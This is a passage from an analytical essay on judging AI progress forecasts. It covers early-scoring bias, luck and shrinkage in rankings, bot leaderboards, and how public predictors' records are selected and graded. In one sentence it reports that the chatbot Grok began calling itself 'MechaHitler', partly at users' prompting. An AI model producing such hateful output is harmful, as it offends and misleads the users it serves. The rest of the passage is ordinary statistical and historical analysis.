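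LEAP also asked when the 80 per cent horizon would reach 8 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Even the lower conversion would reach 8 hours in spring 2027 if it continued at the same pace. All three medians therefore look late, though the superforecasters' median is the closest.

These comparisons depend on how METR measures time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is far larger than the difference between 3.4 and 3.5 hours.

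METR has limited capacity and skips some releases, so it warns against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable models. A forecast could look too high only because METR did not measure the model that would have proved it right.

Many of LEAP's other questions ask for a value at a set date, such as AI's share of US electricity use in 2030, and nobody can settle those early. The panel's first results will therefore come disproportionately from questions that fast progress can resolve early, which will tend to make forecasters who expected fast progress look more accurate than they are.

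### When predictions of fast progress fail first

Early scoring favours optimists when everyone forecasts the same distant deadline. But people often choose their own deadlines, and early scoring favours sceptics when optimists choose near dates and sceptics choose distant ones. Suppose AGI will arrive in 2040. Someone who predicted it by 2028 will be proved wrong when 2028 ends. Someone who said it would not come before 2060 is further from the truth, but nobody can show this until 2040. Someone reviewing failed predictions in 2030 would therefore find only the optimist's mistake.

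The scenario AI 2027, in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly becomes superintelligent, is exposed in this way because its dates are so close. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) describes how the group's own expectations had changed. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, had given a 50 per cent chance that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. The whole group now considers 2027 likely. The main reason was a METR report, from which they calculated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, putting reality five months ahead of the scenario. Anyone who had judged the scenario that summer by the later dates its supporters then gave would have concluded that reality was behind it.

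Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that reality is far behind the AI 2027 scenario. Using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, Naam finds that the task lengths implied by the scenario, at 80 per cent success, are more than 110 times those the companies observe. Part of this gap reflects a difference in the tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, while work inside a company is messier and depends on knowledge that a newcomer lacks. Lifland and colleagues measure the speed of research, while Naam measures the length of jobs an AI can finish, so the scenario could be ahead of reality on one measure and behind it on the other.

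People can also judge their own forecasts too soon. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50 per cent horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 60 per cent chance of it being between 15 and 40. In March, Cotra (2026) called this much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours. The revision was based on a new estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a horizon of 27 hours, which is much closer to the original forecast than to the revision. The newer tasks are harder, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but the January forecast no longer looks like a clear failure.

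### Scoring by deadline or by year

Lehmann's simplest remedy is to score only questions whose deadlines have passed, leaving out the rest even if the event has already happened. On Metaculus, this meant discarding 35 events out of 2,018, and the platform makes such an adjustment in its public track record. The same rule would postpone credit for LEAP's 2040 forecast until 2040, which is a serious drawback if people need to decide whom to trust now.

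A better solution is to ask forecasters in advance for a probability for every year. In the 100-milestone example, suppose all three forecasters assumed constant yearly rates. The optimist's 90 per cent over 15 years becomes 26 per cent over the first two, the perfect forecaster's 50 per cent becomes 9 per cent, and the sceptic's 10 per cent becomes 1 per cent. After two years, an analyst can score all 100 milestones, counting the 91 or so that have not happened as zeros. The perfect forecaster now has the best expected Brier score, at 0.080, compared with 0.086 for the sceptic and 0.111 for the optimist.

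The lead over the sceptic is small because both expected little to happen so soon. About 12 per cent of the time, five or fewer milestones will happen by chance, and the sceptic will come first. Real AI milestones also tend to arrive together, so 100 of them would provide less evidence than 100 independent ones.

If a survey covered only a distant deadline, analysts can estimate the yearly probabilities afterwards. For earthquakes, Lehmann suggests assuming a constant yearly risk. That assumption is less plausible for AI, because someone who expects progress to accelerate may put most of the probability in the later years. LEAP avoids some of this guesswork by collecting forecasts for several points on the timeline. Its median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panelists would agree AGI exists before 2100 and, if so, a 25 per cent chance that this would happen by 2039. These figures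 imply roughly a 20 per cent chance by 2039, which analysts can score that year whether or not AGI has arrived.

Organisers also have to choose when to reward forecasters. Hoga and Lehmann show that even when forecasters report a probability for every year, they have a reason to exaggerate the chance that the event will happen early if the reward comes when it happens. Suppose someone believes an event is equally likely at any time in the next ten years and discounts rewards by 10 per cent a year. They do best by reporting a 62 per cent chance that it will happen in the first five years, although they believe the chance is 50 per cent. Settling each year's forecast at the end of that year removes this incentive, because the reward arrives at the same time whatever the outcome.

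## Skill and luck at the top of a ranking

Even after every question has resolved, a forecaster's score reflects luck as well as skill. Good and bad luck roughly cancel out across a whole group, but not at the top of a ranking, because people usually come first by being both skilled and lucky. The best score in a group therefore tends to overstate the forecaster's skill, and the luck behind it does not carry over to the next tournament.

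Suppose 100 forecasters are equally skilled, with a long-run Brier score of 0.20, and luck typically moves the score on a single question by 0.20 in either direction. Over n questions, luck typically moves a person's average by 0.20/√n, which is 0.04 for 25 questions. If everyone's luck is independent, the best of the 100 averages will be about 2.5 times that distance below 0.20, or about 0.10, even though the winner is no more skilled than the rest. The winner would score about 0.07 with 1,000 forecasters and 25 questions, and about 0.175 with 100 forecasters and 400 questions.

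### How often the best forecaster wins

Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments of 100 yes-or-no questions in which every event had a known probability. The probabilities ran from 5 to 95 per cent in steps of ten, with ten questions at each. Each contestant had a typical error σ. When the true probability was p, the contestant answered p + σ or p − σ with equal chance, independently on each question and never outside 0 to 100 per cent. A contestant's total Brier score over the 100 questions averages

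Σ p(1 − p) + 100σ²

The sum on the left is 16.75 for everyone in this tournament. The other term is the penalty for inaccuracy, which is about 1 point for an error of 10 percentage points and 4 points for an error of 20. Luck can easily outweigh such small differences. The table shows how often the less accurate of two contestants got the better score.

| Error of the more accurate contestant | Other's error: 5 points | 10 points | 15 points | 20 points | 25 points | 30 points |
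|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 13% | 5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 points | – | 23% | 8% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| 10 points | – | – | 22% | 8% | 3% | 1% |
| 15 points | – | – | – | 24% | 8% | 3% |
| 20 points | – | – | – | – | 24% | 9% |
| 25 points | – | – | – | – | – | 27% |

The better forecaster usually wins these pairings, but the best forecasters may not win a large tournament. Aldous tested a tournament of 300 contestants whose errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 points. The most accurate contestants never won, and the winner was most likely to rank around 100th in true accuracy.

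If every event has a true probability of 50 per cent, a perfect forecaster says 50 per cent every time and scores exactly 25 over 100 questions, where lower is better. Someone who says 40 or 60 per cent at random scores 26 on average, but luck typically moves that total by about 1 point, giving them about a 15 per cent chance of beating the perfect forecaster. Among 100 such people, about 15 will do so, leaving the perfect forecaster almost no chance of coming first. Adding more perfect forecasters would not help, because they would all give the same answers and get the same score.

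The paradox depends on some contestants' forecasts being very close to the true probabilities. When Aldous raised everyone's error by 15 points, the better contestants won more often, but still less often than you would intuitively expect. On hard questions about AI, perhaps nobody is accurate enough for the full paradox to appear.

The simulations also assume that contestants make independent errors, whereas real forecasters read the same news and often err in the same direction. Aldous also simulated a contest in which half the contestants always leaned too high and half too low. Contestants near the top in accuracy tended to win when events happened about as often as their probabilities implied, but biased contestants could win when the outcomes were lopsided. Many AI questions depend on how fast models improve, so their outcomes are likely to be lopsided. If an optimist scores well in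 a year of fast progress, we can't tell how much of that was luck by adding more questions from the same year.

### Shrinking a leader's score

Shrinkage corrects an extreme score by pulling it towards the group average:

estimated skill = m + B × (x − m), where B = t² / (t² + s²/n)

Here x is the person's observed average, m is the group's average, and n is the number of questions the person answered. The standard deviation of true skill across the group is t, and the standard deviation of the noise on a single question is s. Skill contributes t² to the variance in observed averages between people, and luck contributes s²/n. B is the share of that variance that comes from skill, so it is also the share of a person's lead that should last.

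If a group has a mean of 0.20, a skill spread of 0.02 and noise of 0.20 per question, then after 25 questions s²/n is 0.0016 and t² is 0.0004, so B is 0.2. A leader with an average of 0.12 is 0.08 ahead of the group. Keeping a fifth of that lead, or 0.016, gives an estimate of 0.184.

| Questions answered | B | Estimated skill of someone who scored 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.197 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.184 |
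| 100 | 0.50 | 0.160 |
| 400 | 0.80 | 0.136 |

With only four questions, the number on AI progress that the XPT's first accuracy report compared, almost none of the lead can be attributed to skill. After 400 questions, an average of 0.12 would be a one-in-6,000 result in this group. It would be reason to suspect that skill varies more than assumed and that the estimate of 0.136 is too cautious.

An analyst can't observe t directly but can estimate it by starting with the variance of the observed averages, subtracting the variance expected from luck, and taking the square root. If the averages in the 25-question example have a variance of 0.0020, subtracting the 0.0016 expected from luck leaves 0.0004, so the estimate of t is 0.02. If the forecasters answered different questions, the analyst first needs to adjust their averages for difficulty.

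### Short records at both ends

Luck affects people who answered few questions the most, so they tend to fill both the top and the bottom of a ranking. Suppose 200 people all have a long-run score of 0.20, and half of them answer 25 questions while the other half answer 400. Scores will range from about 0.10 to 0.30 among those who answered 25 questions, and from about 0.175 to 0.225 among those who answered 400. About a quarter of the people who answered 25 will finish ahead of everyone who answered 400, and another quarter will finish behind them all.

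D'Agostino, McQuinn and Whelan (2010), in *Are Some Forecasters Really Better Than Others?*, studied 309 participants in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters between 1968 and 2009. They divided each squared error by the average squared error for that quarter, then took each person's mean, so a score of 1 is average. For current-quarter inflation, the best forecaster scored 0.000 and the worst 9.6. When they dropped everyone with fewer than ten forecasts, the best score became 0.232 and the worst 3.7.

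Dropping forecasters with short records removes a lot of luck, but it also selects for people who stayed. Making ten quarterly forecasts takes at least two and a half years, and people who left this survey were worse than others at predicting current GDP growth. The remaining group is therefore probably better than the original, and an ordinary forecaster will look worse beside it. The minimum number of forecasts also varies widely between studies. Rich and Tracy required 50 from participants in the European Central Bank's survey, which left between 21 and 34 people for each type of forecast.

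Requiring a minimum number of forecasts biases a ranking less when forecasters who leave are as accurate as those who stay. In *Do Any Economists Have Superior Forecasting Skills?*, Qu, Timmermann and Zhu (2020) found no material difference in accuracy between the two groups in Bloomberg's survey of economists.

Shrinkage makes it possible to keep every forecaster in the ranking, because a short record has a small B and its score ends up close to the average. But if people who answer few questions are less skilled than others, pulling their scores towards the average of the whole group overstates their skill. It would be better to pull their scores towards the average of people with similarly short records.

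### Testing whether leaders beat chance

D'Agostino and colleagues asked how good the best records would look if all forecasters had equal ability. They took the errors from each quarter and reassigned them at random among the people who had answered that quarter. Each simulated forecaster therefore joined and left when a real one did, and faced the same easy and hard quarters. They repeated this 1,000 times and compared the real scores with the simulated ones.

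The table gives the results for current-quarter GDP growth. The range in brackets contained 90 per cent of the simulated scores. The fifth percentile is the score of someone who did better than 95 per cent of the group.

| Forecasters included | Best | Fifth percentile | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 309 | 0.016 (0.000–0.025) | 0.249 (0.156–0.326) | 21.5 (3.7–15.8) |
| At least ten forecasts | 0.321 (0.255–0.482) | 0.503 (0.531–0.632) | 6.7 (2.0–3.4) |
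| At least ten forecasts, without the worst fifth | 0.405 (0.320–0.560) | 0.591 (0.589–0.693) | 2.2 (1.6–2.5) |

In the full sample, the leaders did no better than chance. Among people with at least ten forecasts, those near the top beat chance, but D'Agostino and colleagues attribute this mainly to a few terrible forecasters. They simulate chance by reshuffling forecasts among forecasters, which spreads the terrible errors over everyone. This makes the simulated scores worse, so the real leaders look good by comparison. Without the worst fifth, the remaining forecasters were about equally accurate. D'Agostino and colleagues conclude that few forecasters are really better than others, but that some are really worse, perhaps because they do not take the survey seriously.

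However, that last step makes skill harder to detect. D'Agostino and colleagues removed people for scoring poorly, which narrows the differences due to both luck and ability among those who remain.

Testing many forecasters can also make some look skilled by luck. If 1,000 people with no special skill take a test that one in 20 passes by luck, about 50 will pass. Qu and colleagues compared individual firms' forecasts of 14 US economic series, such as unemployment and house sales, with the average forecast of all the firms, using as many as 153 firms per series. Taken one at a time, 28 of the 1,273 comparisons significantly favoured the firm, fewer than the roughly 64 expected by luck if every firm were exactly as accurate as the average.

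Qu and colleagues then used resampling to estimate how large the biggest advantage in the whole set of comparisons would be by luck, and counted only advantages that exceeded it. In a test of 1,001 comparisons, only the Canada Pension Plan Investment Board passed, for its forecasts of US payrolls. It had reported forecasts for only five variables, during 2005. When they required at least 25 forecasts, no firm passed.

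Firms can differ in skill even if none of them beats the average forecast, which is hard to beat because individual errors partly cancel out. In one-at-a-time tests on unemployment, 63 of 149 firms did significantly worse than the average. There was also evidence of skill, since 49 firms beat a simple statistical model even after the correction for many comparisons. That correction is so strict that it can miss a forecaster with a small but real advantage.

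### Evidence that skill lasts

Another way to separate skill from luck is to pick the leaders in one year and score them in the next. The Good Judgment Project did this by moving its top performers into elite teams of superforecasters. According to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015), they remained highly accurate over hundreds of questions two years in a row, although many people would have expected them to fall back towards the average.

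AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that about 70 per cent of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. If they had reached the top 2 per cent by pure luck, only about 2 per cent would have stayed there.

Across all forecasters, the correlation between one year's performance and the next was 0.65. If skill is stable and people answer about as many questions each year, this correlation equals B, so about two thirds of a forecaster's lead over the average should last. In the second year, the superforecaster Doug Lorch had the best Brier score, 0.14 on the scale that sums over all possible answers. AI Impacts says this was more than 60 per cent better than the control group, so the control group scored at least 0.35. Pulling 0.14 towards 0.35 with a B of 0.65 gives an expected score of about 0.21. This estimate is too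 harsh because the organisers had already selected Lorch for his accuracy in an earlier year. His score should instead be pulled towards the superforecasters' average, which was much better than 0.35.

The 70 per cent figure is higher than lasting skill alone would explain. If scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.65 from one year to the next, only about a quarter of the top 2 per cent should still be there a year later. The elite teams probably account for much of the difference, since members could share information and encourage one another. The correlation also leaves out anyone who stopped forecasting after the first year.

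Economic surveys also contain some evidence of lasting skill. Clements (2020), in *Are Some Forecasters' Probability Assessments of Macro Variables Better*, applied the reshuffling test to the US survey from 1981 to 2018. The best point forecasts were mostly consistent with luck, but the better histogram forecasts made one or two quarters ahead were not. For growth one quarter ahead, the forecaster a quarter of the way down the ranking scored 0.39, better than the 0.52 to 0.71 expected from luck. For growth a year ahead, the forecaster at the same rank scored 0.80, within the range expected from luck at that horizon.

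Clements suggests that professional forecasters rely more on their own judgement for histograms than for point forecasts, because they can easily find one another's point forecasts in the media but few publish their histograms. AI tournaments usually ask for probabilities, which are more like histograms in this respect, unless participants can see and copy the crowd's forecast.

In 11 of 12 tests on the European survey, Rich and Tracy rejected the idea that all forecasters were equally accurate, but they did not find a stable group of leaders. Some forecasters did better in calm periods and others in turbulent ones. In Rich and Tracy's estimates for unemployment a year ahead, one forecaster ranked first of 28 when the group's average error was 0.25 percentage points and 23rd when it was 2 points. Another rose from 25th to first. The method may exaggerate these reversals, because a chance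 error that makes someone look better in calm periods tends to make them look worse in turbulent ones.

Past accuracy can also help when choosing a group. In *Robust Forecast Superiority Testing*, Corradi, Jin and Swanson (2022) formed small pools of US forecasters, such as the three most accurate over the previous three years, and compared each pool's average with the whole panel's. For nominal GDP four quarters ahead, at least one pool beat the panel in 13 of 32 overlapping tests. At shorter horizons, at least one did so in 11 of 128, about what chance would produce at the 10 per cent level they used. Pools chosen only for years of experience never beat the panel.

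### Why the findings differ

The studies disagree less than they seem to, because skill varies more in some of their groups than in others. The Good Judgment Project recruited volunteers, while the economists were professionals who worked with much the same data and methods. In the shrinkage example, a skill spread of 0.02 gave a B of 0.2 after 25 questions, but a spread of 0.06 would give a B of 0.69. The same test could therefore show lasting skill among volunteers and almost none among professionals, even if the best people in both groups were equally good.

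The length of the records matters too. Superforecasters answered hundreds of questions, while the average participant in the US survey made about 20 quarterly forecasts. The studies also used different benchmarks. Superforecasters outperformed other individuals, whereas Qu and colleagues tested whether anyone could beat the group's average forecast, which is a much higher standard.

Any test that gives each person a single overall score can miss skill when there are reversals like those in the European survey. A forecaster who is excellent in calm periods and poor in turbulent ones may have an average record, and a change in conditions can make last year's leader look only lucky. Likewise, a leading record from a year of steady AI progress may be a poor guide to how a forecaster will do in a year with a breakthrough.

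### Leaderboards for AI forecasters

Bots make the lucky-winner problem worse because one team can enter many of them. Suppose a team enters 20 versions of a bot, each with a long-run Brier score of 0.20, in a 100-question contest. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.20 per question, the best version will score about 0.163 on average, while a rival team with one equally good bot can expect 0.20. Bots that run on the same language model tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the advantage. If they share three quarters of the variance due to luck, the best version will score about 0.18 on average.

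A team can also enter versions that deliberately disagree. If half lean towards fast AI progress and half towards slow progress, one will probably look impressive whatever happens. Aldous notes that people who care only about winning a tournament do best by reporting something other than their true beliefs. A team with many entries can do this at little risk to its reputation.

In three seasons of 2025, Metaculus ran bots that differed in the search service they used to find news. The leading service changed from season to season, and none had a statistically significant advantage. Anyone who saw only one season's results could easily have concluded that the winning service made bots more accurate.

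Selection can also inflate estimates of how much a technique helps. In the Fall 2025 bot tournament, the five best bots that added research and other steps to a language model beat simple bots using the same models by 5 to 11 points per question. Metaculus equated this to about nine months of progress in the models. But those five ranked at the top partly because of luck in that tournament, so the true benefit is probably smaller. Their results in the following season would give a better estimate, as would the average for every bot that added such steps.

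Comparing only the best bots with people is unfair to the people if the organisers choose the bots by their scores on the same questions. A superforecaster with a long-run score of 0.18 would seem to lose to the bot that scored 0.163, although all 20 bots are less skilled. The superforecaster earned that title on earlier questions, so any luck in earning it doesn't affect the new score, but the bot was chosen for a score that includes its luck on these questions. Comparing a single bot with the winner among a thousand people is instead unfair to the bot.

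Organisers can remove this bias by choosing the best bots on one set of questions and comparing them with people on another. Splitting 100 questions in half makes the comparison noisier, because luck then typically moves each average by 0.028 instead of 0.020. The two sets should also cover different periods, because a bot that tends to predict fast progress would otherwise benefit from the same breakthrough in both.

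## Public predictions about AI with no complete record

Most famous predictions about AI appear in essays, interviews and posts, and nobody has a complete list of the predictions made there. Readers see the ones that somebody chose to repeat, and they usually can't find out how many others there were. The organisers of a tournament, by contrast, know who entered and what everyone forecast, so they can work out how much luck helped the winner.

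Suppose 5 per cent of the people who make public predictions are skilled and get 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions right, while the rest guess and get 50 per cent right. A skilled person gets at least eight out of ten right 67.8 per cent of the time, and a guesser does so 5.5 per cent of the time. Among people with at least eight hits, the share who are skilled is

(0.05 × 0.678) / (0.05 × 0.678 + 0.95 × 0.055) = 39 per cent

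Now suppose everyone keeps three such records, perhaps on a blog, a podcast and social media, and shows only the best one. The chance of having at least one record this good is 1 − (1 − 0.678)³, or 96.7 per cent, for a skilled person and 15.5 per cent for a guesser. Among people who show a record this good, the share who are skilled falls to 25 per cent, although the displayed record looks the same as before. Someone who showed all three records, with 24 hits out of 30 in total, would have a 94 per cent chance of being skilled.

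### How misses disappear

Someone who guesses the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions about the future gets about ten right. If eight of the ten misses are forgotten, the guesser seems to be right 83 per cent of the time. This can happen without dishonesty, because people seldom have a reason to dig out an old essay unless its prediction came true. Deleting a post that made a wrong prediction has the same effect. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) links each quotation to an archived copy, but that protects only the posts somebody archived.

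Vague wording lets people decide afterwards what a prediction meant. State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, grades all its predictions in public. It graded its ten predictions from 2025 as two hits, three misses and five partial successes. One partial success was a prediction that opposition to data centres would become a campaign issue and affect the 2026 US elections. The report confirmed only that it had become a campaign issue. The success rate is 20 per cent if partial successes count as misses and 70 per cent if they count as hits. Someone recalling old predictions in an interview will probably count partial successes as hits without mentioning the stricter reading.

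People also become known because of a successful prediction. In 2021 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a blog post imagining the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says of the post, "He got it all right", before listing several things it got wrong. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier forecasting successes among the grounds for its new scenario. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, is a coauthor of *AI 2027*, so his praise was not disinterested.

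If many people had written such posts, luck could more easily explain this success, as it can explain a win in a large contest. The number who did is unknown but was probably small. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, recalls that few people in 2021 expected AI revenue to grow as fast as Kokotajlo did. That makes luck a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

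### What happened with mutual funds

Economists have studied this kind of selection in mutual funds, which tend to disappear when they perform badly. Brown and colleagues (1992), in *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies*, showed that when these funds drop out of the data, past performance can seem to predict future performance even if it doesn't. This happens because some funds take more risk than others.

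Suppose there are 100 steady funds that return zero every year and 100 risky funds that each gain or lose 20 per cent with equal chance. No manager has any skill, and a fund closes after any losing year. After two years, about 25 risky funds remain, each with two gains of 20 per cent. In a database of survivors, every fund that made money in the first year also made money in the second. In a complete list, half of the first year's winners lost money in the second.

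Public forecasters differ in boldness, much as funds differ in risk. If those who make bold predictions stop predicting after a miss, the ones who continue will have been right every time. Their consistency would look like skill, but it would result only from the others dropping out.

Carpenter and Lynch (1999), in *Survivorship bias and attrition effects in measures of performance persistence*, found that survivorship bias also creates false reversals when a fund's survival depends on several years' performance. A fund with a bad first year then needs a good second year to stay open, so the losers that survive seem to recover. Forecasters would seem to recover in the same way if their audience forgave one miss but not three.

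A long public career does not remove survivorship bias. *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (2002) reports that the bias in average annual returns grew from 0.07 per cent in one-year samples to 1 per cent in samples longer than 15 years. Commentators who have kept an audience for decades may likewise be a more selected group than those who started last year.

### Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil made many predictions about what technology would be like in 2009. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided them into 172 claims and recruited nine volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale. The volunteers rated 42 per cent true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false. A separate group, recruited through a site that awarded points for good works, rated 30 per cent true or weakly true and 57 per cent false or weakly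 false. Kurzweil himself counted 127 of 147 predictions as correct, or 86 per cent. When a writer at *Forbes* criticised the predictions, Kurzweil called them "unarguably accurate" (Robertson, *Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 were 'unarguably accurate,' he says*).

Part of the gap comes from deciding what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong split this into two claims, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. A failed forecast about intelligent roads therefore scored 50 per cent. Splitting can also lower a forecaster's score. If three claims depend on a fourth that turns out false, a grader may count four misses where the forecaster counts one.

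Readers of the assessment suggested other reasons for the gap. Kurzweil may believe that new technologies are more widespread than they are, or the volunteers may not have heard of the latest ones. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil is very poor at self-assessment but an acceptable forecaster, because even 30 per cent is far better than chance for claims this specific.

For *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, 34 volunteers later graded 105 claims and judged about half of them outright false. They had to ignore how trivial a claim was, so a prediction that people would breathe oxygen would have counted as true. The claim they rated most accurate was that the human underclass would still be an issue. A forecaster could raise such a score just by adding obvious claims.

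### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) is an outsider's grading of Kokotajlo's 2021 post. The grader picked out 35 claims about 2022 to 2024 and spent about an hour on them, mostly using intuition. The yearly counts add up to 19 right, nine ambiguous or partly right and seven wrong. The grader judged seven of the nine claims about 2022 completely right, compared with seven of the 16 about 2024. The grader changed several scores after consulting Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, so the grading was not fully independent.

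Kokotajlo went through the same post with Collier, who chose most of the claims they discussed. Kokotajlo accepted that he had overestimated how quickly companies would build chip factories, but added that his claims were "insufficiently quantitative" to judge properly. He also thought he was probably wrong to expect a flood of AI propaganda, but said it might be as widespread as he predicted without anyone noticing. That possibility makes the prediction very hard to refute. Some of his errors were underestimates. He expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly with chatbots by 2026, and says the number is already in the billions.

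Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, chose and graded their own claims. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compared 15 of the scenario's numerical predictions with the outcomes and estimated that reality was moving at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. In July 2026, they raised this to about 75 per cent. Averaging the 15 predictions individually would have given 75 per cent from the start, but seven of them concerned computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category instead, which lowered their score.

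The choice of which projection to compare with the outcome also made a larger difference. METR's 80 per cent time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central projection from the authors' April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the line on their published graph, which contained an error. The corrected line is a better guide to what the authors believed, although readers saw the published one.

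The AI Futures Project graded its qualitative predictions more loosely. It judged most of its claims about Agent-1, a fictional AI model, to be broadly correct. A reader of its site asked how they could be, since the scenario's own graph implied that no model as capable as Agent-1 existed yet. The scenario had also predicted that 2025 would bring no unprovoked chatbot incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. Then Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began calling itself "MechaHitler". Users had partly prompted this, and the project left open whether it counted against the prediction.

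By late 2026, AI had moved ahead of the scenario on some measures. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the scenario had the leading AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up research more than the scenario had projected. They admit that even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance to a speed-up that large by then. An earlier success with a scenario did not make their later model reliable.

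The authors' dates have also moved. In a note added in November 2025, they explained that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later. In spring 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but anyone who later quotes only the version that came closest will overstate their accuracy.

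### Sceptics and laboratory leaders

Sceptics' records have the same weaknesses. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, used the same tools to analyse Kurzweil and two critics of AI, Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI methods, graded his own "high confidence" predictions about 2025 and counted 16 of 17 as correct. Some of the outcomes he cites in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* are easy to check, such as the absence of AGI, while others are matters of opinion, such as GPT-5 being "underwhelming". davegoldblatt (2026) collected 2,218 claims from 474 of Marcus's posts. Claude and ChatGPT graded the claims and found Marcus right more often than wrong, especially in specific technical criticisms, but no person checked their verdicts.

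A critic made a very different selection in *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*. In 2020 Marcus listed easy problems that the language model GPT-2 got wrong and concluded that it was time to invest in other approaches. The next model, GPT-3, could solve most of them. Marcus then listed 15 problems that GPT-3 got wrong, and GPT-4 solved most of those. Marcus was right about each model at the time, so a grader will record hits when counting his statements of fact but misses when counting the implied forecast that later models would also fail.

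In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's rapid advance in mathematics. Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", but Todd points out that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. A score based only on Marcus's list of predictions about 2025 would miss his dismissal of Schmidt's forecast.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has one of the most complete public records. On 1 January 2018 Brooks published about 40 dated predictions on self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He has never changed the original wording. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that his predictions have held up well but were slightly too optimistic.

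Brooks still grades his own predictions. He predicted that the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as fulfilling that prediction. A strict grader could disagree, because these models are a form of deep learning. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) also describes a grade called "hemming and hawing", which he introduced seven years after making the predictions. He uses it for developments that seem to have happened sooner than he expected but differ from what their promoters promised, such as robot taxis that rely on remote staff. For his prediction that 50 US cities would not have driverless services before 2028, he relaxed the definition to his own disadvantage by letting these taxis count.

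In many of his predictions, Brooks says only that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, so he is still right if it happens a century later. Optimists who predict that something will happen by a certain year are wrong if it happens any later.

The results for laboratory leaders depend heavily on whom the grader includes. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor chose and graded 12 public predictions about 2025, only two of them by people who run AI companies. Of the 12, one was correct, one was partly correct and ten were false or probably false, mostly because the forecasters expected too much. Taylor warns that people who make striking short-term predictions are more likely to believe in fast progress. Taylor graded Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any single human in 2025 "mostly false", although AI's uneven abilities made it hard to judge.

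Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. Taylor marked this false "in the relevant sense", because the number of lines is a poor measure of programming work. That verdict is open to dispute. Judging the prediction literally would require counting lines and deciding whose code Amodei meant.

Todd concluded nearly the opposite, that almost everyone had underestimated AI over the previous 18 months. He compared surveys of researchers, superforecasters' predictions and his own forecasts with events up to October 2026. Laboratory leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. The two findings are compatible because Taylor mostly sampled bold predictions with short deadlines, while Todd included large groups of cautious people. Todd chose and graded the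 comparisons himself, but he reported his own failures, including a forecast that gave AI a 7 per cent chance of solving a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027.

The table compares the gradings that produced a count.

| Predictions | Who chose the claims | Who graded them | Claims | Right | Right or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, for 2025 | Marcus | Marcus | 17 | 94% | – |
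| Kurzweil, for 2009 | Kurzweil | Kurzweil | 147 | 86% | – |
| Kurzweil, for 2009 | Armstrong | Nine volunteers | 172 | – | 42% |
| Kokotajlo, for 2022–2024 | An outsider | The same outsider | 35 | 54% | 80% |
| State of AI Report, 2018–2025 | Its authors | Its authors | 69 | 48% | 67% |
| Various people, for 2025 | Taylor | Taylor | 12 | 8% | 17% |

The two highest scores are self-graded, but the State of AI Report also graded its own predictions and scored much lower. The rates are also weak evidence of who is most skilled, because some of these people made much harder predictions than others.

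### What makes a public record usable

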